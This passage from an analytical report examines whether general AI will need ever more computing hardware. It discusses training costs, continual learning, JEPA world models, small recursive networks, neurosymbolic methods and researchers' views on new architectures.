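An AI company has to train a model only once, however many copies customers use. Patel points out that a person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer wouldn't be worth training. An AI company can afford to train a model this way because it spreads the cost over billions of sessions. At Nesov's chip prices, the $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP run costs about $25 million before electricity, or 2.5 cents a session over a billion sessions. For common office tasks, AI companies can collect examples and train the model in advance, and their revenue suggests that this is valuable.

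The argument is weaker for rare tasks. If collecting the data for a skill costs $10 million, a million users would pay $10 each, but 50 users would have to pay $200,000 each. Patel thinks many jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data. Finding out how common such problems are would require studying jobs rather than AI.

Long tasks are also difficult to train for. Second Thoughts observes that reinforcement learning yields about one bit of information per attempt, so a month-long project yields one bit a month. A developer with enough chips can run 10,000 attempts at once and collect 10,000 bits in the same month. That works for software projects that a computer can set up and grade, but a real merger or building project can't be copied 10,000 times for practice. Splitting a project into short tasks helps, but a person who finishes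 one part usually understands the rest better, whereas a separate AI agent that handles one part and then loses its memory doesn't pass that understanding on.

People also keep learning at work, whereas current models, in the blog post's words, do everything "in their first hour on the job". Models can learn from their context, but in 2025 Second Thoughts doubted that this amounted to learning new ideas, because models couldn't solve ARC-AGI puzzles from a few examples. Leading models have since mastered such puzzles and the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, so they can learn some new things very efficiently after training, at least in small, closed problems.

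The ability to learn from examples in a prompt seems to depend on inefficient training. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained within BabyLM's limits don't do this reliably, and they cite a study in which the necessary mechanism appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. If the same is true of harder problems, a developer can pay once to train a model on trillions of tokens, and the model will then need only a few examples from each user.

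A model loses what it learns this way when its context ends, unless software saves it. To make the learning permanent, a developer would have to train the model on what its copies have learned, which would again require large amounts of data. Second Thoughts questions whether developers can easily combine what one copy learned as an accountant with what another learned as a therapist. Developers would also have to remove confidential details about the clients.

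## Other architectures and training methods

Most of the estimates so far describe transformers that learn by predicting tokens. A different kind of learner might need far less data or compute, and some prominent researchers have left large companies to build one. The best known is Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Before he left, he said "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models), according to the news site Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. By September 2026 he had taken a stronger position, telling an audience in Paris that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026).

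If LeCun is right, hardware may matter less, depending on how much computation the replacement needs and how much it improves with more.

### Joint-embedding prediction

A program that predicts video pixel by pixel has to predict details nobody could foresee, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which instead predicts an abstract summary of what is missing.

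Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a model at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. During training, software hides parts of each clip. One network, the encoder, turns the visible parts into vectors, and another, the predictor, uses these to guess the vectors for the hidden parts. Training adjusts both networks to reduce

$$\lVert P(E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert_1,$$

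the total difference between the guess and the target. Here $x$ is the visible part of the clip, $y$ is the clip itself, $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor, and $\bar{E}$ is a copy of the encoder that supplies the targets. Without some precaution, the encoder could give every clip the same vector, which would make the predictions perfect and useless. The copy guards against this because training never adjusts it directly to reduce the error. Its parameters only follow a running average of the encoder's.

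Internet video shows what tends to happen next, but not what would happen if a particular robot moved its arm. The researchers therefore froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video paired with a record of the arm's movements. In Pearl's terms, the internet video mostly provided associations, and the robot data provided interventions.

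The system needs a picture of the goal to plan. It samples 800 possible movements, predicts the summary each would lead to, and keeps those closest to the summary of the goal picture. After ten rounds of sampling around the best candidates, the arm makes the chosen move and the system plans again.

Assran and colleagues tested this in two labs that had contributed no training data. The table gives success rates in the second lab, with ten trials per task. Octo imitates recorded demonstrations, and Cosmos is NVIDIA's video generator, pretrained on 20 million hours of video. The researchers trained both further on data from the same robot collection.

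| Task | Octo | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 0% | 50% |

Ten trials is a small sample, but eight successes against none is unlikely to be luck. However, people helped the system in the pick-and-place tasks by supplying two intermediate pictures as well as the final one, and the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

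V-JEPA 2 also needed much less computation to plan. On the same graphics card, Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates, so it spent about a 150th of the time on each one. Some of the speedup comes from predicting summaries, and some from V-JEPA 2 being smaller than Cosmos, which has 7 billion parameters.

Training also took little compute. Assran and colleagues estimated that training their largest model entirely on long, high-resolution clips would take about 60 GPU-years. They cut this by a factor of 8.4, to about seven GPU-years, by using short, low-resolution clips until near the end. On NVIDIA's A100 chips, seven GPU-years is at most $7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, less than an 800th of the trillion-parameter language model's training compute.

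V-JEPA 2 still improved with scale. More videos added 1.0 point to its average score on six recognition tests, a larger encoder added 1.5, and longer training added 0.8. Planning further ahead would also take far more computation, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. But prediction errors build up at each step, so searching more sequences might not be enough.

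### What LeCun has shown since V-JEPA 2

LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in early 2026. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* lists NVIDIA among the investors and compute among the planned expenses. The company had no product or research results at launch, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. In September, ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, described the company as very secretive. The public evidence therefore comes mainly from papers by LeCun and his collaborators.

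One of these, from December 2025, describes VL-JEPA, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that answers questions about images. LeMagIT reports that it performs as well as the best conventional models with 2 billion parameters while using 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. This reduction is useful but smaller than many of the gains developers have made with transformers.

A theorem from May 2026 bears more directly on what chips can do. LeCun, David Klindt and Randall Balestriero proved that, under certain conditions, a version called LeJEPA recovers the real variables behind its observations, such as an object's position and speed. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), the variables must follow a bell-shaped distribution, and the data must cover the possible states fairly evenly.

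The researchers tested this on a simulated arm with two joints. When the data covered the joint angles evenly, the model recovered them with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the data came from a program trained to reach a goal, R² never exceeded 0.5, because the program kept to a narrow range of positions. Using more compute on the same recordings wouldn't supply the missing positions. A second paper from the same month found that current models of this kind are brittle.

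In October, *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reported larger practical gains from training one model to predict the next state and propose actions at the same time. Compared with earlier JEPA systems, success rose from 28.6 to 89.7 per cent on tasks involving a lot of contact with objects. On long tasks it rose from 10.9 to 46.2 per cent, so the system still failed at more than half of them. Planning was 32.3 times as fast, which greatly reduces the hardware a robot maker needs.

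LeCun and Balestriero made a bolder claim at the end of that month. Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* that they say a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. The 660-fold difference is in parameters, not training compute, and a better picture of the physical world may not help much with tasks such as drafting a contract.

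Prediction in an abstract space seems to be a good idea. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, cites a study in which learning to predict rather than reconstruct made a model's internal representations more useful for choosing actions. This approach would probably reduce the hardware needed for robots. Nobody has shown a JEPA system that competes with leading language models at general cognitive work, so there is no basis yet for estimating how much compute one would need.

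### Small recursive networks

A transformer normally passes each token through its layers once. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) introduces the Tiny Recursive Model, which instead passes a puzzle through the same two layers repeatedly and has only 7 million parameters.

The model keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes. In each cycle, it updates the notes six times and then uses them to revise the draft. Three cycles make 21 passes through the network, and the model can run the whole procedure up to 16 times. Although the network takes up very little memory, at the maximum of 336 passes it uses about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 2.4 billion parameters.

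In late 2025 it scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, higher than several large language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training took about three days on four H100 chips and used at most $10^{21}$ FLOP, a 60,000th of the compute for the trillion-parameter run.

However, its training was very narrow. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it on ARC puzzles and similar ones, and made about a thousand variants of each by changing colors and rotating or flipping the grids. The training data included the worked examples from the test puzzles, but not the answers the model was tested on. The model learns a separate label for each puzzle, so it can't attempt a new one without further training. Separate versions of the model solve Sudoku and mazes, but none can follow an instruction in English.

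Large models have since done much better on both benchmarks. The small network still shows that adding parameters isn't the only way to get a model to do difficult reasoning, and it reduces the hardware needed for narrow puzzles. Doubling its layers, with fewer repetitions to keep the computation similar, reduced its Sudoku accuracy from 87.4 to 79.5 per cent because the larger network overfitted its thousand training puzzles.

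### Continual learning and learning from experience

Continual learning would let a system keep adjusting its parameters as it works, so an AI accountant could improve over its first year as a person does. Genewein and colleagues list this among the ingredients current systems lack.

Ordinary training methods handle continual learning badly. New training can overwrite old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Networks can also lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) by training a network to tell two kinds of image apart, then repeating the task with new pairs. Accuracy was up to 89 per cent on early tasks but had fallen to 77 per cent by the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves. The researchers prevented the decline by continually resetting a small number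 of the network's least useful units. This takes little extra computation, but it doesn't solve forgetting.

Continual learning would increase the compute needed to run a model. Processing a token takes $2N$ FLOP, and learning from it takes $6N$. For the trillion-parameter model, learning once from the 6 million tokens of language in a working year would take $3.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, or only a little over four hours on one TPU v7 at peak speed. But if the model needed a thousand passes or practice attempts to learn what a person learns from one, the same year of language would take the chip six months.

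Memory could be a bigger expense. A provider can serve many customers with one copy of a model's parameters, but a customer whose model has changed needs a separate copy. For a model with a trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each, that copy takes 2 TB, more than the memory of ten TPU v7s. Developers can instead freeze the main model and train a small add-on for each customer. An add-on with a thousandth of the parameters takes only 2 GB, though it may not hold everything an employee learns in a year.

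David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Sutton proposed a broader change in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They want AI systems to learn over months or years, mainly from the results of their own actions instead of from human text. Rewards would come from measurable effects in the world, such as a student's exam results or a person's heart rate, and not only from people's judgements of an answer.

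Their best example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs that software can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through trial and error. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. Learning from experience clearly raised the demand for hardware here, because chips produced almost all of the experience. The same will happen wherever simulation works. According to Transformer, Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million real miles and billions more in simulation.

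Sutton also denies that language models are a good example of his bitter lesson. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he accepted that they use enormous amounts of computation, but said they also put human knowledge into a machine. He argued that they learn what people would say rather than what will happen. He expects them to run out of human data, after which systems that learn from experience will overtake them.

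Patel replied that learning from people can be a good start for learning from experience. AlphaGo began with human games and still became superhuman, although AlphaZero, which started without them, became stronger. Developers have moved in the direction Sutton wants by expanding reinforcement learning, but they still start from models trained on human text. Patel and Sutton disagree about how to use computation, but Sutton's alternative would probably need at least as many chips.

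### Neurosymbolic systems

Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. A rule for multiplication works for numbers of any length, whereas a network that learned from examples may fail on unfamiliar ones. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a test in which GPT-4 got 59 per cent of three-digit multiplications right. Newer models do better, but a trillion-parameter model still uses about $2 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP to write one token of the answer, while an ordinary processor can multiply the numbers in a single instruction.

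DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) combines a symbolic program with a small transformer to solve geometry problems. The program uses fixed rules to derive everything it can from a problem. If that doesn't solve the problem, the transformer suggests adding a point or line to the diagram, and the program tries again. The symbolic program alone solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems, and the full system solved 25. The full system still solved 21 when the researchers cut its search to less than 2 per cent of the usual size.

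Where exact rules exist, a trained network can reduce the need for hardware by making the search more selective. But training the network also takes computation. AlphaGeometry learned from 100 million computer-generated examples.

The usual objection to symbolic AI is that people can't write rules for most of what they know. In the 1970s, researchers built a medical program from hundreds of rules that doctors had described to them. According to Transformer, this left out whatever the doctors couldn't put into words. Large language models have also caught up in mathematics with systems that use symbolic provers. In 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, working in ordinary language without a symbolic prover.

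Neurosymbolic AI and scaling are no longer clear alternatives, because leading language models now run code and use proof checkers. Marcus counts this as support for his view. If he is right, neurosymbolic methods have spread mainly as additions to large models and have done little to reduce the number of chips developers buy.

### What researchers expect

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran a survey for a report it published in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76 per cent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general AI.

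This is strong evidence of what these researchers believed, but the question was vague because "current approaches" could mean only larger pretraining runs or also include reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tool use. Results have also changed considerably since then, as the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores shows.

In more recent work, Genewein and colleagues describe the current recipe as pretraining a large transformer on human data, tuning it in several further stages, freezing its parameters, and then giving it time to think and access to tools. They report "relatively broad consensus" that this recipe is not enough for human-level AI. They distinguish evolutions of the recipe, such as continual learning and nearly unlimited context, from paradigm shifts, such as a completely new architecture. They think some evolutions will be necessary, and that paradigm shifts are likely if the evolutions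 reach a ceiling. They therefore leave open the possibility that extending current methods will be enough.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks that ideas have become the main constraint. He divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He says it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", as quoted in the publication Transformer.

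In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that scaling had given companies a safe way to spend money, because they knew a larger run would produce a better model. But pretraining data is limited, and he doubted that a hundred times the scale would transform everything. He said there were now more companies than ideas. He pointed out that the original transformer experiments used no more than 64 GPUs, and concluded that research needs some compute but not necessarily the largest amount in the world. He still thinks big computers matter, because researchers have to test whether an idea works at scale, and because companies that share the same ideas compete on compute. He has an interest in this view, since his company has less hardware than its largest rivals.

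Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also expects a new architecture. In early 2026 he told students he would bet that there is another one to find, with as big a gain over transformers as transformers had over LSTMs. He probably said this in his February talk at TreeHacks, a Stanford hackathon. The Stanford Daily's report on the talk, *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026), doesn't include the remark, but it quotes his prediction that current second-year students will "graduate into a world with AGI in it".

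Altman said that a better architecture probably exists, not that general AI needs one, though Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, takes the remark as an admission that scaling has failed. At another Stanford event, Altman said that betting against the scaling of language models seemed "quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He conceded that the models seem much worse than people at very long tasks that need good judgement. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is more definite. He told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the question of how far text models can go has an answer: "it is going to go to AGI".

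Altman also suggested that AI could help find the new architecture. If so, the search would use a lot of hardware. Dubach describes an early example, Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs. It sped up one component of Gemini's software by 23 per cent, which cut the model's training time by 1 per cent. That saving is useful at Google's scale, but it is a much smaller advance than a new architecture on the level of the transformer would be.

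### Whether a new architecture would make hardware matter less

The transformer is the best historical test of whether a new architecture saves hardware, and at first it did. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani and colleagues trained a small transformer to translate English into German with $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. It beat the best previous system, a combination of several models that had used about 23 times as much compute, so someone who only wanted to match the old quality could have bought fewer chips. Their larger transformer took $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, or three and a half days on eight GPUs.

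Three years later, OpenAI used about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train GPT-3, about 14,000 times as much as was used to train the larger of the two translation models. Training Grok 4 took about 22 million times as much as training that translation model.

One reason is that transformers suit the chips, which have thousands of small processors working in parallel. An LSTM reads a text in order, so it can't process the thousandth token until it has processed the first 999. During training, a transformer layer can process all thousand at once, with the processors sharing the work. Dubach argues that the transformer won because of this more than because of any theoretical advantage.

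Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers also gain more than LSTMs from each increase in compute. A new architecture can therefore reduce the compute needed for a given result and also make additional chips more worthwhile. The same thing happened in 2012, when Sutskever and two colleagues trained the image-recognition network AlexNet on two gaming GPUs and started the rush to train neural networks on them.

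So needing a new architecture does not always mean that hardware matters less. But two cases are a small sample, and probably a biased one, because ever cheaper chips gave researchers a reason to adopt methods that could use more of them.

If the next architecture learned mainly from physical experience, the number of robots or the length of experiments could limit it more than the number of chips. Genewein and colleagues mention that a paradigm shift might involve brain-like or analog hardware, in which case the chips companies had already bought could be unsuitable.

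How much a breakthrough would reduce the need for further growth depends on how much compute general AI would take with current methods. Suppose a new architecture brought the same 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for the transformer. A requirement of $10^{29}$ FLOP would fall to about $3 \times 10^{26}$, less than xAI used to train Grok 4. A requirement of $10^{35}$ FLOP would still be more than 500,000 times Grok 4's training compute after the gain, so developers would need further breakthroughs as well as many more chips.
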